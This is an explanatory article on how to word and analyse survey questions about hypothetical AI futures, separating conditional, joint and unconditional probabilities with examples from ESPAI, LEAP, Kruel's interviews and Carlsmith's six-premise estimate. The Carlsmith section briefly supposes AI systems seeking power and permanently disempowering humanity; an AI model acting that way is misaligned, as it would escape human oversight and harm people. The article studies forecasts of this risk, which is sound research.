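# How to word survey questions about hypothetical AI futures so that respondents answer the question intended

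## What a question about future AI asks for, and how an answer can miss it

Surveys about the future of AI ask people to estimate things like the year machines will outdo humans at every task, the share of jobs that could be automated, or the chance of a disaster. Researchers have put such questions to AI scientists since at least 2009, and more recently to experienced forecasters and the general public. Many of the questions are hypothetical, meaning they describe an AI system that nobody has built and ask what would happen if it existed. Two people can give the same answer to a hypothetical question while holding quite different beliefs.

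Suppose three respondents, Ana, Boris and Chen, all answer 5% to the question "What is the probability that human-level AI causes a catastrophe?" Ana thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of ever existing and is certain to cause a catastrophe if it does. Boris thinks it has a 90% chance of existing and, if it exists, about a 5.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Chen thinks it has only a 20% chance of existing, but her answer of 5% assumes that it will exist. By her estimates, the chance that human-level AI both exists and causes a catastrophe is 1%.

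A newspaper would report the same figure for all three. But if engineers announced tomorrow that human-level AI had arrived, Ana would expect a catastrophe, while Boris and Chen would each still put the chance of one at about one in twenty.

### The quantities a question can ask for

A hypothetical question has two parts. The assumption, written A, is the state of affairs that the respondent has to suppose, here that human-level AI exists. The consequence, written H, is what may or may not follow, here a catastrophe caused by AI. From these two parts come three different probabilities. The conditional probability, P(H given A), is the chance of the consequence supposing the assumption is true. The joint probability, P(A and H), is the chance that both come true, and it equals P(A) × P(H given A). The unconditional probability, P(H), is the chance of the consequence with nothing supposed:

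P(H) = P(A) × P(H given A) + P(not A) × P(H given not A)

The last term covers the worlds in which the assumption fails. Whether it matters depends on how the question writer defines H. If only human-level AI can count as the cause, H cannot happen without A, the last term is zero, and the unconditional probability equals the joint one. If any AI can count, a weaker system might also cause the catastrophe. Suppose all three respondents put that at 1% in a world where human-level AI never arrives:

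| | P(A) | P(H given A) | P(A and H) | P(H), any AI as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 100% | 5% | 6.0% |
| Boris | 90% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Chen | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.8% |

Ana and Boris agree on the joint probability, while Chen is more optimistic. Boris and Chen nearly agree on the conditional probability, but Ana's differs from theirs. The question's wording doesn't specify which probability to give, so it makes little sense to ask which of them misread it. A government needs the conditional probability to decide whether to permit the construction of such a system, and the joint probability to divide a budget among all the dangers of the century.

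A respondent who gives the conditional probability when the question is about the joint probability overstates the joint probability by a factor of 1/P(A). That factor is five for Chen but would be only 1.1 for Boris, which is too small to notice. The confusion therefore distorts answers most when respondents doubt the assumption.

### The surveys that supply most of the evidence

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research organisation, sends to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds surveyed researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The survey's central concept is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

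*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) also covers the 2022 round. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

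| Round | Venues | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

(Older accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round, among them AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*; a later correction to the code and the data cleaning moved the date by a year.)

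Response rates this low raise the concern that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written by the researcher who led all four rounds, says that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similar, the same as the median for all respondents. This is decent evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the sample, but it does not make the sample representative of the whole field. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the 2024 round under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

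The objection matters much less for studying wording, because ESPAI often assigns respondents at random to different versions of a question. Whoever the respondents are, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary sampling error comes from the version they saw.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, and its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Many of the panel's questions are about the next few years. In one, respondents estimate what share of American working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Portfolio gives the experts' figure as 18% and the public's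 median as 10%.

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 and other dates, first alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023.

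### Conditional and unconditional answers in the same survey

ESPAI's 2023 questionnaire asked for both kinds of probability, so readers can check real answers against the identity above. One question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and asked them to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. Another question, which made no such assumption, asked for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The average answer was 16.2%.

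Those averages are in the wrong order, with P(H) higher than P(H given A). P(H) is a weighted average of P(H given A) and P(H given not A), so it has to lie between them. If both questions concerned the same H, at least some respondents would have to think AI more likely to ruin humanity if HLMI never arrives than if it does, which hardly anyone can believe.

More probably, respondents had a different H in mind for each question. Some may not count disempowerment as "extremely bad", and the wording of the outcome changes extinction estimates in any case. Dividing 100% among several outcomes also makes respondents leave room for the good ones, while a question about extinction alone does not. Both questions had a median of 5%, and Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent. That seems fair for the typical respondent, since someone who is nearly certain that HLMI will exist one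 day should give almost the same number to both questions. The discrepancy comes from the people who gave high numbers, and it is enough to prevent us from using the two averages to infer how likely respondents think HLMI is.

The survey's dates for HLMI do not fill that gap either, because the question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Anyone who combines those dates with a probability of catastrophe is implicitly assuming that no war or collapse will disrupt science before HLMI arrives.

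The forecast dates for HLMI also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If ESPAI had asked for the joint probability that HLMI arrives and causes a catastrophe by 2050, the answers should have risen sharply over that year, even among respondents who had not changed their minds about how dangerous HLMI would be.

### Where an answer goes wrong

Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), describe answering a survey question as four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and reporting that judgement in the form the survey offers. Someone asked "How often did you see a doctor last year?" has to decide whether the dentist counts, remember the visits, count or estimate them, and give a number. People can make mistakes at any of these steps, and there are more ways to do so when the question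 is about future AI.

Respondents can understand the same question differently. Boris took "human-level AI causes a catastrophe" as asking how likely it is that human-level AI arrives and causes a catastrophe, while Chen assumed its arrival and judged only whether it would cause one. Definitions in the questionnaire do not always help. ESPAI told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", that is, to consider when machines could do the work and ignore whether anyone would use them. Yet in 2023 the forecast gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but from their trials of the questions they suspect, among other things, that some respondents were still thinking about adoption.

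Another of their questions, about a hypothetical past, asked how much of the last decade's AI progress would have been lost if an input such as funding or researcher effort had been halved. Far more people than the survey team expected answered 0% or 100%, meaning that halving the input would have prevented none or all of the progress. The team took this as a sign of possible misunderstanding, and no other explanation seems likely.

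Respondents have little relevant experience to recall, because nobody has lived alongside a machine that outperforms people at everything. They may instead draw on whatever happens to come to mind, such as a film, last week's headlines or a colleague's argument. Even specialists may not have a settled view. In the 2023 round, only 10.3% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. People who had barely thought about the matter gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. AI Impacts uses this to show that enthusiasts did not drive the result. But 5% may also be what a polite and numerate person writes down when asked about something grave and unfamiliar.

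At the judgement stage, respondents have to do the arithmetic of the identity, usually in their heads and in a few seconds. They can make this easier by dropping a term or by answering a simpler question, such as how dreadful the scenario would be. ESPAI shows how hard it is to detect that substitution from the answers. When it asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether people rated a scenario highly because it seemed disastrous, because it seemed likely, or both. That question at least asked openly for concern. If a respondent to a probability question substitutes dread for likelihood, the resulting percentage looks like any other.

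Respondents then have to turn their judgement into a number. AI Impacts discusses the concern that people with little practice in probabilities write 5% when their belief would be better expressed as 0.01% or less. The answer format can also shift the number up or down, since people answer the same question differently in percentages than in odds. A respondent who refuses to suppose the question's assumption can skip the question or write zero, because the form has no box for "this will never happen". Skipping was rare in ESPAI's 2023 round. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and even the most-skipped one got answers from 90%. Little data is therefore missing, but if respondents did reject a premise, most of them did so by giving a number, and their answers can't now be distinguished from the rest.

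### Why these questions are harder than ordinary ones

A pollster who asks people how they will vote has advantages that someone writing a question about future AI lacks. Voters have voted before, and both they and the pollster know what an election is. Most importantly, the election takes place, so within weeks the pollster can see whether a bad question led to a bad forecast.

"Human-level AI" has no agreed meaning, so each survey supplies its own definition, which respondents may not adopt. Outcomes will also come too late to expose a badly worded question. Even on the 2024 round's earlier dates, HLMI has only an even chance of existing by 2042, and its long-run effects on humanity would come later still. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction against the event, because nobody would survive it. LEAP's questions about the next few years are easier to check, because somebody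 can measure working hours in 2030. But skill at forecasting working hours may not carry over to catastrophes, and respondents don't have to imagine a world very unlike this one to answer a question about working hours.

Without outcomes to check answers against, researchers have to compare answers with other answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects (differences in answers caused by wording or format that should not matter) among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues conclude more bluntly about their own data that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question greatly change the result, even the average of thousands of answers is not an accurate guide. Comparing wordings can show that at least one failed to get at what the researcher wanted to know, but it cannot by itself show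 which one, and the survey team mostly does not claim to know in the ESPAI comparisons.

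## Asking separately about a scenario's assumptions and its consequences

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed researchers a short list of questions about AI risk and published their replies. He wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the interviews and gives the final wording of the questions. In an earlier wording, Kruel asked how important it is "to figure out how to make AI provably friendly to us and our values" before anyone tries to build an AI that can reason well enough to modify itself radically.

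*Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, which Kruel published in January 2012 or later, includes replies from five researchers. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, wondered what would have happened if the Wright brothers had been required to prove an aeroplane safe before building one. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist, compared the idea to forbidding births until a baby's DNA could be used to prove that it would never sin. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona replied that AI could not go beyond specialised assistants until researchers had solved problems such as vision and language understanding. William Uther, who answered an older version of the question, thought the goal worthwhile for a small number of researchers but not urgent, because superintelligence was far off. Alan Bundy did not answer directly, but wrote that questions like this made him want to start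 by "questioning the implicit assumptions behind them".

Wang and Hall mainly objected to the word "provably", and would probably have done so however Kruel had phrased the rest. Cohen addressed the assumption, explaining why such an AI was a long way off. Uther did give a view on importance, but he had already lowered it because such an AI was far off. We can't tell from their replies how important Cohen or Uther would have thought the work if self-modifying AI had been close.

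A commenter on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* proposed asking two questions about every hypothetical, one about the probability that its assumptions will hold and one about what follows if they do. The commenter also suggested telling experts more plainly that the question was hypothetical, so that they would describe the consequences "instead of commenting on plausibility of the assumptions". The suggested wording began "Suppose, hypothetically, that in 100 years it will become possible to build" the AI in question, then asked how important it would be to find out, by that time, how to make the AI friendly before running it.

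Someone, probably Kruel himself, objected that this wording suggests its own answer. An expert who is asked to suppose that a dangerous AI will be possible, and then asked how important it would be to make it safe, might as well reply "How important is your life to you?" The objector thought the real dispute was over whether the hypothesis is true. The commenter answered that anyone who wants to know how likely people think the hypothesis is should ask them directly, separately from any question of value. Besides, not all experts had given the obvious reply. Some said AI would be safe by default, others that trying is pointless because nobody can guarantee safety, and others that too much worry about safety would deprive the world of useful inventions.

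The commenter is mostly right. The objection works against a question that asks respondents to suppose the AI is dangerous, and the commenter's version did not do that. But the experts' varied replies were to Kruel's original wording. They show that experts disagreed about the consequences of advanced AI, but not whether they would still have disagreed after reading "suppose". Kruel could have settled this by giving each wording to half of the experts. Instead, Kruel dropped "provably friendly" and asked how important it is to research the risks of such an AI before attempting to build one. This removed the word that had annoyed Wang and Hall, but each expert still had to decide whether to rate the research as less important because such an AI seemed remote.

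The commenter's version is also limited, because it is no longer about today. An expert could call the work vital "by that time" and still think nobody needs to start for another eighty years.

Kruel put one question in explicitly conditional form and also wrote it in mathematical notation. He asked for the probability of human extinction given that someone creates an AI that is capable of self-modification and not provably safe. Cohen answered "near zero", partly because he thought that humanity, if it kept rejecting science, would first "destroy the research base that can produce intelligent machines". That is a reason to doubt that the AI will ever exist, but Kruel had asked respondents to assume that it does. Uther, by contrast, reasoned from a supposition. He expected that if someone started a system that set out to kill everyone, everyone else would destroy it quite quickly.

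Pat Hayes was one of the people interviewed in *Interview series on risks from AI*. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives his answer to the question about human extinction as "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." He may have meant that the AI in the question was ludicrous, or that extinction was. Kruel's list of questions also included one about when AI would match humans at science and programming, but the extinction question was about a different machine, so an answer to the first would not have shown which Hayes meant.

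### Three questions in place of one

The commenter's proposal also needs a question about cases where the assumption is false. The question writer first lists everything the respondent has to assume and checks that the list includes no part of the consequence. In an older wording, Kruel asked about extinction as a result of "badly done AI". He defined the phrase fairly neutrally, as self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe, but a respondent who remembers only the label is already assuming that something went wrong.

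The writer then asks for P(A), P(H given A) and, where it could matter, P(H given not A). For instance:

1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI exists that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
2. Suppose that such AI does exist by the end of 2050. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100?
3. Suppose instead that no such AI exists by the end of 2050. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100?

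Suppose a respondent gives a 60% chance that such AI will exist by 2050, a 5% chance of the outcome if it does, and a 2% chance of the outcome if it doesn't. The joint probability of the AI and the outcome is 0.6 × 5% = 3%. The chance of the outcome occurring without the AI adds 0.4 × 2% = 0.8%, so the unconditional probability of the outcome is 3.8%. More than a fifth of that total comes from the answer to the third question.

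The third question is safe to omit only when the consequence is defined so that it can't happen without the assumption, as when A is "such AI exists at any time before 2100" and H is "such AI causes human extinction before 2100". If the assumption has an earlier deadline, the AI could arrive after that deadline and still cause extinction before 2100. For example, if the AI arrives in 2051, the assumption has failed, but there are still 49 years in which the AI could cause extinction.

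All three questions have to use the same assumption, with the same date and definition, or the answers can't be multiplied. The same people also have to answer all three. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues got HLMI dates from 1,714 respondents and answers about HLMI's long-run impact from about 2,700. Even if the two questions had shared an assumption, many of the people who answered about impact would not have given a date.

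Three questions take longer than one, and ESPAI gave many of its questions only to random subsets of respondents in order to keep the survey short. A writer who can afford only one should choose it by what the answer is for, and say in the report which probability it was. (Scenarios that rest on a long chain of assumptions raise a further difficulty, since every link could have its own question.)

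The same division works for questions about importance. The writer can ask how likely the AI is, how important the safety work would be if the AI were coming, and how much of that work people should do now. Uther answered all three as if they were one question.

### Which question comes first

Supposing something can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some participants to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (published in 1978). Each group rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. The effect was in the same direction in a second experiment, about a college football team's coming season.

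In a 1991 review of such experiments, Derek Koehler concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it, including imagining the event or explaining how it might have come about. He argued that people who temporarily adopt a hypothesis start to interpret the evidence as if it were true and are slower to consider alternatives.

When respondents read "Suppose that such AI does exist by the end of 2050", they have to imagine that the assumption, A, is true. If they estimate its probability, P(A), after imagining this for a minute or more, their estimate will probably be too high. They should therefore estimate P(A) first. In a survey with several scenarios, they should estimate P(A) for every scenario before they suppose any of them is true.

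This order can still bias the other two answers. Respondents have already pictured AI causing human extinction when they reach the third question, which may raise P(H given not A). Swapping the second and third questions for a random half of respondents at least keeps the effect from always biasing the same answer.

The opposite order, supposing first, may have an advantage. A person who has just written 1% for A may find it silly to discuss what would follow, or may feel that a high conditional answer would look inconsistent. But people who have already stated their disbelief have less reason to work it into the next answer, as Cohen may have done. Neither Carroll nor Koehler studied forecasts about AI, and an election between two familiar candidates is much easier to picture than a machine that can do every job. The size of the effect on AI questions is therefore a guess, but experiments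 support its direction, while none support the advantage of supposing first.

Earlier questions can also make an event seem further away. Before ESPAI asked when machines could take over all occupations (FAOL), it asked about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents therefore reached the main question with a hard-to-automate job fresh in mind. Grace and colleagues list these preliminary questions among the possible causes of the 69-year gap between the 2023 forecasts for all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations. They can't isolate the effect because the two questions also differed in their definitions and in whether they included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

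### When a single rating covers likelihood and severity

Many surveys ask how worried people are, which combines the judgments about assumptions and consequences that the procedure above separates. ESPAI, for example, asks how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve. In the 2023 round, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

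Those two results look the same but may reflect very different beliefs. A researcher might think an engineered virus unlikely but capable of killing millions, and AI-assisted repression nearly certain but less deadly. The first belief would justify spending on prevention and vaccines even if the virus never appears, while the second would call for action against repression already under way. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but no later analysis can remove it because respondents never rated likelihood and severity separately.

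*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study had 272 participants and three rounds, from September to November 2025, and covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, participants distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

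Respondents answered twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each answer is therefore a set of conditional probabilities, P(level of harm | scenario).

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
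|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The first, second and fourth risks have the same mean severity, but the experts gave competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing one another) a noticeably lower chance of catastrophe. A fifth risk, false or misleading information, had a slightly lower mean severity, 3.44, and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Its expected harm lies more in the middle of the scale, a difference that a single rating of concern would not have shown.

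Saeri and colleagues also asked all participants to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and the resulting ranking differed from the ranking by severity. Overreliance on AI or unsafe use of it ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside a person's own field may have been more salient, or that experts cared about things the severity scale missed. The two rankings also drew on different sets of respondents, because everyone chose concerns from the full list but rated severity only within their own expertise. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than a split-sample experiment, but it suggests that "how concerned are you?" is a poor substitute for asking about likelihood and harm.

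The study did not ask how likely either scenario is, which is the first question in the procedure, so its figures can't be turned into unconditional probabilities. Suppose an expert accepts the table's figures for dangerous capabilities and thinks business as usual has a 70% chance and pragmatic mitigations 30%. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then 0.7 × 21.5% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 18.7%. This calculation still assumes that only these two scenarios are possible, but governments might do far more than is "pragmatic" or abandon protections they already have. The study's most quotable result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, is conditional on business as usual.

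For someone choosing a policy, comparing the columns matters more than either column alone, and doesn't require assigning probabilities to the scenarios. But the fall from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics is an imperfect measure of how well mitigation works because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, the largest falls were in risks that started high and so had further to fall.

### Turning a conditional date into an unconditional one

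The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 asked about the assumption first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked what year they would expect this to happen, if it happens. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

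The median expert gave an 80% probability that the majority will agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute's heading for this result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition, which appears only in the text below.

Imagine one person who holds exactly these beliefs. To find her unconditional chance of a majority agreeing by any given year, multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

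| By | Chance, given that a majority agrees before 2100 | Chance with nothing supposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

She puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, so the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not must be later. Her overall chance is 80% of her conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That happens between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 or 2058 if her chances rise evenly between those dates.

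The same division works for any P(A). A person who gave the same conditional dates but a P(A) of 60% would need a conditional chance of 83% to reach an overall chance of 50%, and she reaches that only after 2065. Someone whose P(A) is below 50% never reaches an overall chance of 50% before 2100, however early her conditional date. If a survey published only conditional dates, she could look like an optimist about AGI even though she thinks it will probably not arrive this century.

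Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, so someone with those beliefs would have an unconditional median later than 2047. Even apart from the differing definitions, comparing either date with the 2047 forecast for HLMI from ESPAI's 2023 round is risky because the surveys set different conditions. LEAP's excludes futures in which AGI comes after 2100 or never, while ESPAI's excludes those in which a major disruption holds back science.

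The calculation is valid for one person, but the published figures are medians of a panel, and medians need not combine in this way. Suppose three panelists give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40% that the majority will agree before 2100. Their probabilities that it will agree by 2050, given that it does so before 2100, are 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, the same as LEAP's, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the panelists' unconditional probabilities for 2050 are 85.5%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. To find the panel's unconditional median date, the institute would have to calculate a date for each panelist and then take the median.

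### Combining the answers of different people

Means have the same problem. Take two respondents, Dana and Emil:

| | P(A) | P(H given A) | P(A and H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Emil | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 30% | 23% |

Their mean joint probability is 23%. Someone who had only the two published means would multiply 50% by 30% and get 15%. The missing eight points are the covariance between the two answers, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

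mean of P(A and H) = mean P(A) × mean P(H given A) + covariance

Dana is above average on both questions and Emil is below average on both, so the covariance is positive and the product of the means underestimates the mean joint probability. If they exchanged their conditional answers, Dana's joint probability would be 9% and Emil's 5%. The two means would stay at 50% and 30%, but the mean joint probability would drop to 7%. The mean joint probability, which readers are likely to want, can therefore differ threefold even when the published means are the same.

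The people who expect powerful AI soonest may often also worry most about it, in which case multiplying the average answers would usually understate the joint probability. If the same respondents answered both questions, analysts can avoid relying on this guess and should multiply each person's two answers before averaging the results. If the consequence can also happen when the assumption is false, each person's unconditional probability should include their answer to the third question before averaging.

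Analysts can also average the conditional answers in more than one way. The simple mean, 30%, describes what a typical respondent thinks would follow from A. Dividing the mean joint probability by the mean P(A) gives 23% / 50% = 46%, which weights each person's conditional answer by the probability they gave A. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what to expect once A has come true. Dana gave A nine times the probability that Emil did, so if A comes true, that is evidence that she understands the subject better, and the second average gives her answer nine times the weight of his.

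The choice of average matters more when some respondents think the assumption almost impossible. Adding Farah, who puts P(A) at 0.1% and P(H given A) at 90%, raises the simple mean of the conditional answers from 30% to 50%, but the weighted mean stays at 46%. Her joint probability is 0.09%, and it would barely change if her conditional answer were 10%. The mean joint probability drops from 23% to about 15%, as it should, because her doubt about A is a real opinion and counts in full.

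Farah's conditional answer needs special treatment in a report on what people think would follow from A, but not in estimates of joint or unconditional probabilities. Deleting the answers of everyone below some value of P(A) would remove sceptics from the sample, and an analyst who had already seen the data could choose a cut-off that gives a preferred result. It is better to keep everyone, publish both the simple and the weighted mean, and show the conditional answers separately for people who gave A a low, middling or high probability. The choice of average makes little difference if the groups agree, but readers should know about any disagreement before they quote either figure.

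If a respondent gives P(A) as exactly zero, the usual definition of conditional probability, P(A and H) / P(A), becomes zero divided by zero. Their answer to the conditional question can still be informative. An engineer who is sure that nobody will ever build a certain bridge can say whether it would stand, and a researcher who is sure that HLMI is impossible may have a considered view of what it would do. The weighted mean ignores this researcher's answer, which is right if the survey is meant to produce a forecast. The simple mean includes it, which is right if the aim is to understand how experts think the danger works. A respondent who writes zero for both questions is more suspicious, since the second zero may be a refusal to suppose the assumption at all. The analyst can at least count these double zeros and report the results with and without them.

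## Deciding how many assumptions to separate

The examples so far have had a single assumption, but most of the AI catastrophes people worry about need several things to go wrong in turn. Someone has to build the AI, someone has to put it to use, it has to get out of control, and people have to fail to stop it. A question writer could ask about every step and multiply the answers:

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step n given all earlier steps)

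The formula is exact for any number of steps, but respondents' answers are imprecise. A respondent who gives 80% to each of six steps ends up with 26%, while one who gives 70% ends up with 12%. Few people could say whether 70% or 80% better reflects their view of a hypothetical machine, yet choosing 70% more than halves the result. With two steps, the same respondents would get 64% and 49%. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over six answers, but a habit of answering slightly low distorts the result more with every step.

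### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in April 2021, built the best-known chain of this kind. He estimated the probability that AI seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 (loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity). He considered AI that makes plans, understands what gaining power would do for those plans, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

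Twelve reviewers then published comments on his argument, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment gave superforecasters nearly the same survey. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares Carlsmith's answers with those of the superforecasters and two reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer.

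| By 2070, supposing the rows above | Carlsmith | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
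| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | no answer | 70% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer disagree about nearly everything, but they would have seemed to agree in a survey with one question. Wallace doubts that such AI will be possible by 2070, but expects serious trouble if people build unsafe versions of it. The engineer is almost sure that it will be possible and thinks that people will catch its failures early. If it became possible and affordable next year, Wallace's answers would imply a catastrophe probability of about 17%, and the engineer's only about 2.5%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three, so arguing with them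 about when powerful AI will arrive would be pointless.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise he had changed. Raising the fifth premise alone from 40% to 80% would take the product from 5% to 10%. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

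A chain also follows only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith points out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, for instance if someone built it out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or deployed it by accident. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for these other routes. A survey could instead cover them by also asking, for every step except the last, how probable catastrophe would be if that step failed. This would take eleven questions instead of six.

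Respondents would have to be patient. Even the superforecasters, who had chosen to spend their time on a long report, had difficulty with six premises. One gave two forecasts because a key term had two possible meanings. The spreadsheet recorded another's answer as 0.01%, but the written review suggested anything from "well below" 0.5% to 5%.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

Nate Soares, one of the twelve reviewers, thinks Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from the format. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability not far from 50%, which pushes the product of n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. This is usually called the "multiple-stage fallacy".

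It has two parts. One is that respondents don't properly suppose the earlier steps. By the time someone reaches the fifth premise, four unwelcome things have already happened, and a world in which they all happened is probably one where AI is hard to control or governments are incompetent. The later answers should reflect that. Suppose a respondent thinks there is an even chance that we live in a "careless" world, where each of six steps has a 95% chance, or a "careful" one, where each has a 45% chance. Considered separately, every step has a probability of 70%, and multiplying those gives 12%. But the true probability of all six is half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.45⁶, or 37%. To get there by multiplication, the respondent would have to answer as follows:

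| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given the earlier steps | 70% | 79% | 86% | 90% | 93% | 94% |

Hardly anybody adjusts each answer in their head to account for all the earlier assumptions. If each question begins with "given all of the above", respondents know they should adjust their answers, but not by how much.

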